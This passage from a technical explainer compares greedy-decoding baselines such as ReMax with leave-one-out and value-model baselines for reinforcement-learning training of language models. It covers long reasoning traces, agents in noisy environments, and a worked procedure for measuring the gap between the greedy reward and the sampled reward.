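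The original model was also most uncertain at these important tokens, so they account for more of the gradient than their number suggests. Suppose 2% of tokens are even choices between two options and the other 98% have a top probability of 0.99. The expected squared length of a token's gradient with respect to the logits is 0.5 for an even choice and 0.02 for a near-certain one, so the unimportant tokens still contribute about two thirds of the total.

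Time-dependent SCST computes a separate greedy baseline for each token, so it could generate about 50 million tokens for a trace of 10,000. Running it only at 200 uncertain positions spread evenly through the trace would still take about a million tokens, 100 times the trace's length. PPO's value model takes less compute at this length because it scores every position in one pass.

Training can also be restricted to the most uncertain tokens. Akgül and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this matched training on all tokens with GRPO. It should also work with a greedy baseline, though dropping tokens changes the expected gradient. The case against greedy baselines for long outputs is based on measurements of where training changes a model and on reasoning about noise, not on a direct test of how a greedy baseline performs as outputs get longer.

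### Agents and random environments

Li and colleagues designed ReMax assuming that generating text is fast, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, and the reward comes once at the end. The first two assumptions often fail for agents that call tools, browse websites or talk to users. Their runs take many turns, and the replies they receive can vary even when their actions do not, so two greedy runs on the same task can earn different rewards.

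On a task that samples complete nine times in ten and greedy decoding always completes, the greedy reward estimates the samples' mean reward as accurately as the average of nine samples would. If a server failure ruins one run in five, the samples' success rate falls to 0.72, with a variance of 0.20. The greedy run then gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average squared gap from the mean is 0.17, which makes it only as accurate as 1.2 samples.

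If the developer controls the environment, the sampled and greedy runs can share the same random events, so the server fails on both or on neither. In this example, the expected squared advantage then drops from 0.37 to 0.08, below the 0.20 that the exact mean reward would give as a baseline, because subtracting the greedy reward also removes the effect of server failures. The gradient stays unbiased as long as the shared events do not depend on the agent's actions and the two runs do not interfere with each other. If the sampled run edits a database that the greedy run then reads, the baseline depends on the sampled output and the gradient can become biased.

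In agent tasks, a greedy run can also be unrepresentative of sampled runs. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to search a code repository and report which files a bug involves. On 450 held-out tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.110 with greedy decoding and 0.306 with one sample at temperature 0.9. It produced a report on only 21% of tasks with greedy decoding, against 72% with sampling, though its greedy reports had higher recall (0.517 against 0.426). If the find rate were the reward, the greedy reward would be about 0.2 below the sampled mean on average. The experiment used supervised training and compared decoding methods only at test time. It supports the claim that greedy agent runs can be unrepresentative, but it is not evidence about noisy environments.

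A greedy run that never commits to an answer may also use up its whole turn budget. If each run takes a lot of compute, training on every run with leave-one-out averages as baselines makes more sense. A learned baseline is another option. On maths, coding, tool use and instruction following, Choi and colleagues' linear probe often predicted average reward more accurately than a separate value model as large as the policy.

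### How to check a greedy baseline before training

A practitioner can measure the gap between the greedy reward $r(\hat{y})$ and the expected sampled reward by generating one greedy rollout and eight sampled rollouts for each of a few hundred training prompts, using the sampling settings planned for training. For each prompt, the average of $(r - r(\hat{y}))^2$ over the eight samples estimates the reward variance plus the squared gap. Subtracting the sample variance $s^2$ of the eight rewards, computed with a divisor of seven, leaves an estimate of the squared gap. Squaring the difference between the greedy reward and the mean of the eight samples is worse, because the error in that mean would inflate the result.

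Here is an example with three prompts and rewards of 0 and 1.

| Correct samples out of 8 | Greedy answer | Reward variance | Average squared advantage | Estimated squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | right | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.214 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| **Average** | | 0.179 | 0.250 | 0.071 |

The ratio of the average squared gap to the average variance is 0.071/0.179 = 0.4, so the greedy reward is as accurate a baseline as the mean of 1/0.4 = 2.5 samples. Training with it is 40% noisier than with a leave-one-out baseline and the same number of rollouts. It is still much better than no baseline, because subtracting it reduces the average squared reward from 0.5 to 0.25.

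If the ratio is above 1, one extra sample would be a better baseline. Below 1, the choice depends on speed. At two rollouts per prompt, ReMax could process 1.57 times as many prompts as leave-one-out in the same time on the short chat replies, so it is the better choice if the ratio is below about 0.57. On the long reasoning trace, it could process only 1.10 times as many, so the ratio must be below about 0.10. At a ratio of 0.4, the greedy baseline is therefore better for the chat replies, and leave-one-out is better for the reasoning trace.

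The estimates for single prompts are unreliable and can be negative, so only the averages matter. Three prompts are too few in practice because one can have a large effect on the result. If the greedy answer to the third prompt had been right, its estimated squared gap would be 0.75 and the ratio would rise to 1.8. With 300 prompts, the check takes 2,700 rollouts.

The check relies on the simple model's assumption that gradient length is unrelated to reward. When output lengths vary a lot, weighting each sample's squared advantage by its number of tokens gives a rough correction. Recording how often greedy and sampled outputs hit the length limit also helps, since a large difference suggests loops. The gap changes as the policy does, so practitioners should repeat the check during training, especially after the first few hundred updates.
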